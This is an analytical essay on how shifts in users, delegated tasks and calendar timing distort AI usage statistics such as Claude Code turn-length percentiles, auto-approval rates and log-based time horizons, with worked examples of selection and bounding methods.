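Suppose a product logs a million turns a week, and 1,000 of them last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. New users then add another million turns, all short. The 1,000 long turns are still there, but the longest 0.1% now contains 2,000 turns, so the 99.9th percentile drops to the old 99.8th percentile, the length that 2,000 of the original turns exceeded.

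The size of the drop depends on how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. Quantities with a few very large values often have roughly a Pareto tail, in which the share of turns longer than x is proportional to 1/x^α. With an exponent α of 2, turns of twice the length are four times as rare. The new percentile is then

45 / 2^(1/α) = 45 / √2 ≈ 32 minutes

The percentile falls by 13 minutes even though nobody has given the agent less freedom. This assumes an exponent of 2, which is plausible for coding agents. In Jellyfish Research's data, the 99th percentile is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94 minutes, which implies an exponent of about 1.85. With that exponent, the percentile would fall to 31 minutes.

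Anthropic's first explanation for the fall is that its user base doubled, which could easily account for a drop of this size. If new users supplied half of all turns and produced long turns about three quarters as often as existing users did, the percentile would fall from 45 minutes to about 42 minutes, the figure Anthropic compared with METR's time horizon.

But Anthropic's other hypothesis, the end of the holidays, covers the same weeks, and Anthropic's chart pools all users. Counting long turns would help separate the two explanations. If new users only diluted the data, the weekly number of turns over 45 minutes would stay the same while the percentile fell. If existing users went back to smaller jobs, that number would fall too. Anthropic could also chart the percentile for only the accounts that existed before January.

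Dilution by new users may also have hidden part of the earlier rise. Claude Code was already gaining users quickly in the autumn, so existing users' longest turns may have grown by more than the published near-doubling. Anthropic similarly says that the stable median is what it would expect if inexperienced people kept joining.

The people who use a particular model can change in the same way. Jellyfish Research found that the 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Jellyfish thinks users were exploring what the new model could do. Enthusiasts with long jobs may instead have switched first, with everyone else following later.

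### Auto-approval and interruption by experience

An influx of newcomers affects measures of autonomy because new and experienced users supervise agents differently. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

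Users who trust the agent enough to auto-approve its actions also interrupt it more, because they have to stop it while it is working. Users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, since they can reject a bad one before it happens. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input.

This makes both figures easy to misread when a product is growing. Suppose experienced users auto-approve in 40% of sessions and interrupt 9% of turns, while new users auto-approve in 20% and interrupt 5%. If the experienced share of both sessions and turns falls from a half to a quarter, overall auto-approval drops from 30% to 25% and interruptions drop from 7% to 6%. Nobody's trust in the agent has changed, but a reader could take the drop in auto-approval as a sign of less trust and the drop in interruptions as a sign of more.

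It is harder to establish whether individual users become more trusting with experience. Anthropic published its curves in mid-February, and they cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months must have averaged about five a day. So the right end of the curve includes only very heavy users, who may have turned on auto-approve in their first week, while the left end also includes people who barely tried the product. Anthropic could check this by drawing the curve only for people who eventually reached 750 sessions. If their auto-approve rate was already near 40% at the start, experience made little difference.

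Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise may also come from people discovering automatic approval, which they would have liked from the beginning. Anthropic later made auto mode the default on four types of plan (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), so the February curve is a poor guide to how people who joined after that use the product.

Anthropic can't measure user tenure in its API data. In that data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, and that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. The logs don't show how much each explanation contributes.

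### Tenure and success

The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index asked whether people who have used Claude for longer get better results. It compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using a regression of this form:

success = a + b × (long tenure) + controls

With no controls, conversations from users who signed up earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to be judged successful by Claude than conversations from users who signed up later.

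Longer-tenured users also bring different tasks, which might be easier for Claude. Anthropic therefore added fixed effects for tasks to the regression, so that it compares long-tenured and newer users doing the same task, such as a financial analysis of a company. The gap shrank to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 points when Anthropic then added fixed effects for the model, the country and the use case (work, personal or coursework).

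The estimate with the most controls isn't necessarily the best one, because the task could be a mediator or a confounder. It is a mediator if people learn from experience which tasks suit Claude, and a confounder if programmers simply signed up earlier and have tasks that Claude does well. Both could be true, so it is better to read the three estimates as answers to slightly different questions.

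Longer-tenured users delegate more in some products but not in others. In the March data, they were more likely to work through a task with Claude over several rounds and much less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. An influx of new users could therefore lower the auto-approval rate in Claude Code while making chat conversations look more autonomous.

Something like this may have happened between November 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic reports that rising sign-ups brought more casual users to its chat app. The average schooling needed to understand a user's prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and users gave Claude slightly more autonomy. But newcomers probably weren't the whole explanation. In the February sample, the schooling level of prompts rose by almost a year for each additional year since the user signed up. For tenure alone to explain the 0.3-year drop, average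 tenure would have had to fall by nearly four months within a three-month period, which would take a very large number of new users.

### Expertise in Claude Code

Tenure is an indirect measure of skill. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python but knows which accounting rules a Python script must enforce counts as an expert.

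Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These rates are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. If novices' share of sessions rose by 20 percentage points, overall verified success would fall by about three points even if the model did not change.

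Expert users also got more work out of each prompt, about 12 actions compared with five for novices. Much of this gap is associated with other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions, compared with 2.4 times without the controls.

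Claude's ratings of users' expertise may exaggerate the effect of expertise on success, because Claude bases them on the same transcript it uses to judge the outcome. One signal of expertise is whether the user tends to correct Claude or the other way around. If a session goes badly for some other reason, the user may look like a novice. Rating expertise from the opening prompt alone would reduce this problem. The sample also has only about 1.7 sessions per person, so the analysis mostly compares different people and can't show what happens as someone becomes more expert.

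In the study's sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, and everyone else 29%. Both rates rose over the seven months, and the gap stayed about the same. A change in the balance between the two groups could change the overall rate, but it couldn't raise the rate in both. The rise could still reflect changes within each group, such as a smaller share of novices.

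### Learning, early adopters and survivors

Anthropic's preferred explanation for the success of long-time users is that they learn by doing. It also gives two alternative explanations: early adopters may have been different from the start, and people who got poor results may have left.

Early adopters clearly differ from later users in what they ask for. In the March data, the kinds of request with the highest average user tenure included AI research, startup fundraising and version control, while those with the lowest included haikus, sports scores and party food. Task fixed effects control for this difference, but not for differences in skill between people who make the same kind of request.

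ChatGPT's user base has changed too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that early adopters were disproportionately male and that the gap later narrowed sharply. TechSpot (2025) reports that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

Such newcomers don't explain every change in use. Non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use, but more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within cohorts (groups of users who signed up in the same period). People who had already joined were sending a larger share of non-work messages.

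Early adopters differ between products, so an analyst can't assume they are always young, male and technical. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) studied an online shopping platform where 6.1% of users had adopted the AI assistant by July 2025. Adoption was higher among women, long-standing customers and older people. Users aged 50 or over were 4–5 percentage points more likely to adopt than those under 24. Heavy shoppers also adopted more, but they saw the assistant's button more often, so the difference may reflect exposure rather than greater interest.

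Survivorship bias can produce an apparent gain from experience even if nobody learns. Suppose 100 equally active people join. Half have work that suits the product, and 60% of their sessions succeed. The other half succeed in only 40% of sessions, so the average is 50%. Six months later, each person's success rate is unchanged, but only 40 of the well-suited users and 10 of the others remain. The average is now 56%. This six-point gain is slightly larger than Anthropic's uncontrolled gap.

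Users leave often enough for this to matter. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) grouped each model's users by the month they started using it. About 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using that model five months later. (*The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) puts the Gemini figure at almost 35%.) Even in these unusually loyal cohorts, most people had left, and later cohorts left much faster.

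Aubakirova and colleagues think the loyal users had found the first model that could do some valuable job and built their systems around it. They treat a loyal early cohort as a sign of a jump in capability. That may be right, but later users also had newer models to switch to, so when users started may explain part of the difference. The data ends in November 2025, so it covers only about two months for people who started in September. A fair comparison would measure every cohort after the same number of months and account for which competing models were available at the time.

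These departures also complicate comparisons between models. By the time a replacement comes out, many of the old model's dissatisfied users have left, while the new one attracts people who are just trying it. An analyst who compares the two models' success rates in that month's logs may therefore overrate the old model.

The remedy is to study retention separately from adoption. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), which examines a rollout at Microsoft, uses one statistical model for when engineers first try the coding agent Copilot CLI and another for whether they keep using it. An engineer counts as retained after using the tool on at least five days in the 14-day period starting with the day of first use. The study leaves out anyone who started within 14 days of the end of the data, because these recent adopters could otherwise look like people who had given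 up.

An AI company that tracks users over time could compare the first-week success rates of people who stayed and people who later left. If those who stayed were already five points ahead, survivorship could explain much of the gap in success between long-time and new users. Survivorship would be a poor explanation if both groups started level and the people who stayed then improved. Even then, the comparison wouldn't show whether they improved because they learned or because the model got better.

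### Date, sign-up date and tenure

Anthropic expects to separate learning from cohort differences and survivorship more cleanly over time. One obstacle will remain however much data it collects. A user's tenure is today's date minus the sign-up date, so the three can't vary independently. Suppose the success rates in a log look like this:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in January | 50% | 51% | 52% |
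| Joined in February | | 50% | 51% |
| Joined in March | | | 50% |

Exactly these numbers could arise if the model never changed and users gained one point for each month of experience. They could also arise if users learned nothing, the model improved by one point a month, and each new cohort was one point less skilled than the one before.

The algebra is short. Let p be the date, c the sign-up date and a the tenure, so that a = p − c. Suppose the success rate, apart from a constant, is

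αp + βa + γc

Adding any number k to α and subtracting it from both β and γ changes the prediction by k(p − a − c), which is always zero. We therefore can't use the log to determine the three slopes separately.

Following one cohort from month to month measures the combined effect of improvements in the model and product and of users' added experience. Comparing cohorts on a single date mixes the effect of experience with differences between the cohorts. Anthropic's March regressions make the second kind of comparison, since they use one week of data in which everyone with long tenure is also an early adopter. The shift toward personal messages within ChatGPT cohorts comes from the first kind, so it could reflect people growing used to the product or changes in the product that affected everyone.

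Only the straight-line trends are impossible to separate. If every cohort improves quickly in its first month and then levels off, whatever the date, that slowdown is evidence of learning. Learning can't explain a five-point jump that happens in every cohort on the same day.

An analyst needs information from outside the log to separate the straight-line trends. For example, a company could keep some users on an unchanged model and product for several months. If those users still did better over time, learning would be a more likely cause, since neither the model nor the product had improved. Measuring tenure in sessions instead of months also breaks its exact link with the calendar, but it brings back the problem with the auto-approval curve, where the people with the most sessions are the heaviest users.

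If an analyst enters all three variables, statistical software will often still produce an answer by dropping one of them, which amounts to assuming that it has no separate trend. In the table above, an analyst would conclude that users learn and the model does not improve if the software drops the sign-up date, and the reverse if it drops tenure.

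## Changes in the tasks people delegate

Even if a product keeps the same users, the work they give it may change from month to month, and they never give it all their work. A log contains only the tasks people chose to give an AI, usually because success seemed likely. For example, an engineer with ten tasks might give an agent the four that suit it, and the agent might succeed at all four. The log would then show a 100% success rate, regardless of whether the agent could have done the other six.

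A success rate depends on people's judgment about what to delegate as well as the model's ability. If users could predict perfectly what an agent can do, and delegated only that, good and bad models alike would succeed every time. Real users predict less accurately, and they will also try a task that will probably fail if asking takes one sentence and success would save a day.

The tasks people delegate can be quite different from their work as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis made up 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it.

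Usage data can also miss failures in tasks that people do delegate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and identified failures from places where the developer corrected the agent. If a developer fixed a small bug by hand without telling the agent, the log contains no correction. This method is especially likely to miss minor coding errors, so it understates both the number of failures and the proportion that are minor.

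### METR's transcript study

METR built the AI judge described earlier for a February 2026 study that tried to measure time savings from logs alone. Its author, Amy Deng, collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, Deng calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

Deng measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was using several sessions. For the time without AI, the judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. Failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents counted as zero.

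The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest estimate, 11.6, kept an average of 2.3 main agents running at once, while the person with the lowest, 2.1, rarely ran more than one. In the most extreme transcript, the agent evaluated 23 software tools in response to two human messages. The judge estimated that this work would have taken a human 13 hours, which gave a factor of 196.

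Deng calls these figures a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests (proposed code changes) and would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated human time. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI makes it take so little effort.

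The judge also tends to overestimate. Its time estimate was longer than the human one in most of the 34 comparisons. It counts a task as successful if the user leaves without complaining, and it evaluates each transcript separately, so it can count work that a later session undid. Its estimates are also based on a generic experienced engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in and would have finished sooner. When Deng asked several of them how much time Claude Code had saved, all gave lower figures than the calculated ones.

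The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. If a researcher gets a fourfold speed-up during four hours of coding and none during four hours of meetings, they do work that would previously have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, an overall speed-up of 2.5 times. The speed-up measured from transcripts is therefore an upper bound on the overall speed-up, but a soft one, because the same person might save even more time with AI tools that the study didn't cover. Deng thinks this is unlikely for these staff.

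The study covers a single month. If a repeat found a higher factor, it would be hard to tell whether the models had improved or people had run more agents at once or taken on more Cadillac tasks. Epoch AI used a similar judge on 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier and about 1% in late 2025. Epoch AI also treats these figures as upper bounds, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different.

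METR has since studied Anthropic's usage data through the company's pilot for outside researchers. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports early findings that newer coding models may save more time than older ones. If people give newer models bigger tasks, some of that difference comes from the choice of task.

### Time horizons drawn from usage

METR's time horizon comes from tests, but Anthropic calculated something similar from usage data in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index. It sampled a million chat conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025, then used Claude to judge whether each had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed for the same work. Anthropic grouped the results by task using O*NET, a US government database that divides occupations into tasks, and fitted a straight line relating success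 rate to human time.

In the API, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the trend line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In the chat product, the success rate fell so slowly that Anthropic had to extrapolate to about 19 hours to reach 50%. METR's estimates of the 50% point were two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about five hours for Opus 4.5, which was released just after the sample was taken.

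The chat figure doesn't mean that Claude was five times as capable in chat. Overall success was 67% in chat and 49% in the API. A chat conversation can include many rounds of correction, whereas each API record is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job. The two products also attract different work, since API customers look for tasks they can automate and chat users often want something they can refine.

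METR assigns the tasks and gives no help, whereas Anthropic's users choose their own tasks. Users are probably more selective about long tasks, which take more effort to set up and waste more time if they fail. This selection would make the line flatter.

The two methods also define a long task differently. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but a chat conversation containing five separate one-hour requests could look like five hours of work. Anthropic's line is based on averages for whole O*NET tasks. A category that averages 3.5 hours may contain ten-minute requests and two-day projects, so the line can't show how success changes as a particular job gets longer.

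The API figure falls between METR's two estimates, but this is weak evidence that the API data and METR's tests measure the same thing. METR's estimates also depend on how it analyzes the tests. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modeling mistake lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

A better model would not necessarily lengthen a usage-based horizon. Anthropic points out that users may respond by bringing the model harder versions of the same O*NET task.

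### Small steps and early exits

User corrections can make an agent's success rate fall much less as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds at any one-hour step 80% of the time, and a five-hour job consists of five such steps. Without help, it completes the job 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Now suppose a user checks each step and asks for one retry if it fails. If the retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole job 0.96⁵ = 82% of the time. With the same model, the success rate falls by 47 percentage points between one-hour and five-hour tasks without the user's corrections, but by only 14 with them.

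Failures that end early can also flatten the curve of success rate against task length. Suppose users delegate 200 half-hour tasks, of which 160 succeed (80%), and 100 five-hour tasks, of which 40 succeed (40%). In 30 of the long failures, the user gives up almost immediately, so the transcript contains only a small part of the job and a classifier labels it a half-hour task. The measured success rates are then 160 in 230 for short tasks (70%) and 40 in 70 for long ones (57%), which shrinks the gap from 40 points to about 12. Estimating a task's length from the user's opening request would avoid much of this error, at least when the request describes the whole job.

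### Coding leaves the chat product

Work can also move from one product to another. Computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, fell from 40% of Claude's chat conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. Their share of API traffic rose from 44% in August to 46% in November. Anthropic reports that coding kept moving to the API in the following months as Claude Code grew.

Between November and February, the chat product's average task became slightly simpler, even as Anthropic released better models, Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6. The average US wage for the kind of work people brought fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, and the estimated time a person would need to do it fell by about two minutes. Anthropic attributes the lower wage figure mostly to an increase in simple factual questions and to coding work moving out of the chat product. In the API, the average value of tasks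 rose.

Anthropic estimates that the software development requests people make in chat would take a person about 3.3 hours each, and personal life management requests about 1.8. If a product gets 40 software requests and 60 personal ones, the average is 2.4 hours. If half of the software requests then move elsewhere, the average falls to just under 2.2 hours, even though neither kind of request has become easier.

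The average in the API could fall too. It was 1.7 hours in November, so a 3.3-hour coding job would raise it if counted as one task. But Claude Code splits work into smaller calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. If the job arrives as ten 20-minute calls, it lowers the API's average after already lowering the chat product's. Someone looking at both charts might conclude that people were giving Claude shorter jobs everywhere.

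Combining the products doesn't solve this if each record still counts equally, because one coding conversation has turned into ten records. Adding up estimated human hours for each type of work across both products would be better. The job then contributes about 3.3 hours in whichever product it happens, if the estimates for its pieces add up to the estimate for the whole.

### Comparing narrow categories of task

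Benchmark researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving every agent the same work. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 software tasks, apart from some runs that broke down, so the comparison holds task difficulty fixed. Researchers using logs can come closest to this by comparing results within narrow categories of task.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, compared acceptance rates by task type for 7,156 pull requests from five agents. Acceptance ranged from 84% for routine chores to 55% for performance improvements. OpenAI's Codex had a much higher overall rate than Cognition's Devin (78% against 62%). Devin was slightly ahead on software tests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

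Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while new features' share of its work grew by 9.8 percentage points. Features are harder to get accepted than most other work, so Pinna and colleagues suggest the rise may understate Devin's improvement. But the effect of this shift in tasks must be small. Even if all the extra features replaced documentation, which has an acceptance rate 16 points higher than features, the overall rate would fall by only 0.098 × 16 = 1.6 points.

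This calculation assumes that the features didn't get harder. In Claude Code, jobs within a category did grow, judging by Anthropic's estimates of what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the estimate rose by 32% for sessions that fixed broken code and 43% for sessions that built something new. Comparing bug fixes from those two months would therefore mean comparing smaller jobs with bigger ones.

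Broad task categories can completely hide a change in the tasks people delegate. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that the share of "directive" chats, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. They concluded that a change in the mix of tasks wasn't responsible, because the rise appeared across many occupational categories. But within programming, requests to create code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of all chats, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. If people delegate new programs more fully than bug fixes, this shift caused part of the rise within programming. The directive share had fallen to 32% by November.

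METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a huge speed-up on logged tasks can come with almost no gain in value, because people can switch so freely to the tasks in a category that AI speeds up most. Narrower categories reduce this problem, but they soon have too little data. Pinna and colleagues had only 139 pull requests from Claude Code, and none in one of their nine categories.

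### Reweighting to a fixed mix

Once an analyst has a success rate for each category, the next step is to average them using the same mix of tasks every month:

Y* = Σₖ wₖ*yₖ

Here yₖ is the success rate in category k, and wₖ* is that category's share of a fixed reference mix. This applies the within-group idea from the decomposition formula to tasks. The reference mix can be an earlier month of usage or an estimate of how people spend their working time.

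For example, suppose Claude Code succeeds in 80% of researchers' data analysis sessions and 60% of their other sessions. With the session shares that EconoTimes gives, the average success rate across sessions is 0.481 × 80 + 0.519 × 60 = 70%. Weighting by researchers' estimated time instead gives 0.276 × 80 + 0.724 × 60 = 66%. The 66% figure describes research as a whole only if the tasks people delegate are typical of their category. If researchers ask for help with the easiest tenth of their writing, reweighting treats the other nine tenths as equally easy. Reweighting also can't produce a success rate for a category in which nobody has delegated a task.

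The choice of reference mix matters even more for estimates of productivity. METR imagines an engineer who completes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight code changes a day. The productivity gain is 33% if measured on the old mix, which now takes six hours instead of eight, and 50% if measured on the new mix, which takes eight hours instead of 12.

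The gain in value lies between those two figures if the engineer knows how much AI helps and divides the day to produce as much value as possible. The figure based on the old mix is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching, and the one based on the new mix is too high because the engineer wouldn't have attempted so many code changes without AI. In a second example, where AI makes code changes five times as fast, the limits are further apart, at 67% and 200%. Transcripts contain only the new tasks, so time savings calculated from them fall near the upper limit.

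### Bounds on the missing tasks

Reweighting relies on an assumption about the tasks people kept for themselves. The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach, which calculates the best and worst results those missing cases would allow.

Suppose a company's engineers have 1,000 tasks in a month. They give 400 to an agent, which completes 360, so the log shows a success rate of 90%. The agent's success rate on all 1,000 tasks could be anywhere from 36%, if it would have failed the other 600, to 96%, if it would have completed them. The range can't be narrowed using only the logs and the task count.

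After a new model arrives, the engineers delegate 700 tasks and the agent completes 595. The bounds are now 59.5% and 89.5%. Both lie inside the old range, so the new model could be better or worse on the full set, even though completed tasks have risen by 65%. Few people would believe that the old model could have done every task the engineers withheld. Under the milder assumption that withheld tasks would succeed no more often than delegated ones, the upper bounds fall to 90% for the old model and 85% for the new one, but the ranges still overlap.

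Bounds become more useful when something unrelated to difficulty changes how much people delegate. Suppose the company had sent a randomly chosen group of its engineers a reminder to use the old model. Out of 1,000 similar tasks, this group delegates 600, and the agent completes 510. That is 200 more tasks and 150 more successes than without the reminder, so the agent succeeds at 75% of the tasks that people delegate only when prompted. If it would succeed at no more than 75% of the remaining 400, its success rate on the full set is between 51% and 81%.

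### Selection models

The economist James Heckman's selection model goes further and gives a single estimate. It has one equation for whether somebody delegates a task and another for the result. People delegate when zγ + u is above zero, where z contains things that affect the decision, such as the reminder, and u stands for everything the analyst can't see. The result is xβ + e, where x describes the task and e is again unseen. If people delegate tasks that they privately expect to go well, u and e are positively correlated. The average result among delegated tasks is then

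xβ + ρσλ(zγ)

Here ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, and the term containing them is the selection bias. Heckman's model assumes that u and e are jointly normal, which determines λ. The value of λ is about 0.97 when people delegate 40% of tasks, 0.64 when they delegate 60%, and zero when they delegate everything.

The formula is meant for a continuous result, such as a quality score, and analysts normally use a related model for success or failure. But the success rates above can still illustrate how it works. Without the reminder, the rate was 90%, so xβ + 0.97ρσ = 90. With it, the rate was 510 out of 600, or 85%, so xβ + 0.64ρσ = 85. Solving the two equations gives a ρσ of about 15 and an xβ of about 75, so the estimated success rate on all 1,000 tasks is about 75%.

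That estimate needs a record of the tasks people didn't delegate, perhaps from the company's task tracker, because a product log can't show what share of their tasks they delegated. The reminder must also change only whether people delegate. If it included tips on writing better instructions, it would change the results too. Nobody in either group delegated the last 400 tasks, so the estimate for them comes entirely from the assumed normal distribution. Without something like the reminder, the whole correction may depend on that assumption.

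The company could check the model's 75% estimate by giving the agent a random 100 of the 600 tasks that engineers withheld when they had no reminder. If the agent completed only 40, the estimate for all 1,000 tasks would be (360 + 0.4 × 600) / 1,000 = 60%, give or take about six points, so the model's estimate would be too high. The extra runs would take less time than a long dispute over the correction, but someone would have to write the instructions as carefully as a willing user would.

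### Tasks that drop out of experiments

Selection can bias a randomized experiment too. METR (2026) asked 57 open-source developers to submit tasks, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those. AI reduced completion times by an estimated 18% among developers from METR's earlier study and 4% among new recruits, but neither result rules out a slowdown. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, since the missing tasks are the ones on which developers expected AI to help most.

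The economist David Lee devised a way to bound a treatment effect when some cases drop out after random assignment. Suppose developers finish all 100 tasks when they can use AI and only 80 of 100 when they can't. Then a fifth of the tasks in the AI group are ones that developers would have dropped without AI. Nobody knows which, so Lee's method removes the longest fifth, then the shortest fifth instead, and each time compares the remaining 80 tasks with the 80 finished without AI.

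Suppose 20 of the AI group's tasks took one hour, 60 took three and 20 took eight, while the 80 tasks finished without AI took four hours on average. Without correction, the AI group averages 3.6 hours per task and AI seems to save 0.4. If the 20 tasks that developers would have dropped without AI are the eight-hour ones, the AI group's other 80 average 2.5 hours and AI saves 1.5. If they are the one-hour ones, the other 80 average 4.25 hours and AI adds 0.25. The method assumes that forbidding AI never makes a developer more likely to finish a task, which seems reasonable here.

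Lee's bounds apply only to tasks that developers would finish whichever condition METR assigned. They can't account for tasks that developers never submitted, because those were missing before assignment. METR listed giving everyone the same task as one alternative, and later did this when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6.

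## Weekdays, holidays and school terms

The tasks people delegate also change with the calendar. Someone might ask an AI to fix a company database on Tuesday and plan a birthday dinner on Sunday, so a usage figure can differ between two dates even if the users, the model and the product are the same.

### Weekdays and weekends

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index tracks usage by day and hour. Personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Weekend use shifted away from business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks and towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. This shift was largest in high-income countries.

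The personal share of conversations can rise at weekends without anyone having more personal conversations. Suppose users start 100 conversations on a Friday, of which 35 are personal. If they start 35 personal conversations again on Saturday but only 35 others, the personal share rises to 50%. Distinguishing a rise in personal use from a fall in other use requires the number of conversations as well as the percentages.

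The mix of coding tasks in Claude Code also changes at weekends. Backend architecture, API debugging and data storage lose the most share, while AI agent design, quantitative trading and games gain the most. The work people still do on nights and weekends tends to be in better-paid occupations, even when Anthropic excludes computer and mathematical jobs. A public holiday could therefore raise both the share of personal use and the average value of the remaining work.

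The people who use a tool at weekends may also differ from those who use it on weekdays. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) found that programmers accepted 23.5% of an AI tool's suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. But people who normally coded only during the week accepted fewer suggestions when they worked on a weekend. The weekend average was apparently higher because different people were coding. To detect this, an analyst would need to compare each user's weekends with the same user's weekdays.

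### What a seven-day sample misses

Earlier editions used seven-day samples, which included each day of the week once. The weekly cycle therefore didn't distort them, but readers couldn't tell from a sample whether its week was typical.

Suppose personal use is exactly 35% on weekdays and 50% at weekends, and every day has the same number of conversations. A normal week averages

(5 × 35 + 2 × 50) / 7 = 39.3%

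If one weekday is a public holiday and people behave as they do at weekends, the average is

(4 × 35 + 3 × 50) / 7 = 41.4%

Someone comparing the two weeks would find a two-point rise in personal use, caused entirely by the holiday. If weekends and holidays had half the normal number of conversations, the averages would be 37.5% and 39.1%, so the holiday would still add 1.6 points.

Deadlines can matter much more. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on the average day in May. They stayed about as high on April 15 and dropped sharply on April 16. A seven-day sample ending on the 15th would have found at least three times the May share, even if the other five days were ordinary, because (2 × 8 + 5 × 1) / 7 = 3. A sample starting a day later would have missed the peak. (May may itself be a quiet month for tax questions,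 so the peak might look smaller against a whole year.)

With continuous sampling, Anthropic can see when such a peak begins and ends, and can measure how much ordinary weeks differ from one another.

### Coursework in November and February

Between the November 2025 and February 2026 samples, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude's chat conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, which leaves work at about 46% in both. The fall in coursework may partly reflect school breaks rather than students losing interest, as Anthropic notes that some countries were on winter break during the February sample. It reports in a footnote that coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points where the term was active.

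We can use these figures to estimate how much of the fall the breaks caused. If coursework would have fallen by 5 points everywhere without the breaks, then the breaks caused the other 7 points of the 12-point fall in the countries that had them. For the overall fall to be 7 points, those countries must account for about two sevenths of conversations, since 5/7 × 5 + 2/7 × 12 = 7. The breaks therefore explain about 2 of the 7 points overall, or between 1 and 3 once we allow for rounding in the 19% and 12%.

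The academic calendar may also explain some of the remaining decline. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that students asked an AI course assistant more questions as the semester went on, with peaks typically before midterms and finals. November and early February are both term time, but many American students are approaching finals in November and have barely started a new semester in early February.

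The influx of casual users probably contributed as well, since Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements brought in many first-time users during the sample week. The game may also have temporarily increased questions about sports, one of the types of personal query that grew.

The winter breaks are a poor explanation for the small rise in autonomy between the two samples. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* (2026) reports a rise from 3.38 to 3.41 out of 5. If the breaks replaced coursework with personal requests in 2% of conversations, those requests would have to score 1.5 points higher than the coursework to raise the average by 0.03. For comparison, Claude Code conversations average only 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations.

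### Holiday hobby projects

Anthropic suggests that Claude Code's longest turns got shorter from mid-January partly because holiday hobby projects ended. This is plausible, but those turns had been getting longer since late September, and holiday projects can't explain most of that increase. At most, the holidays made the January peak higher and the later fall steeper.

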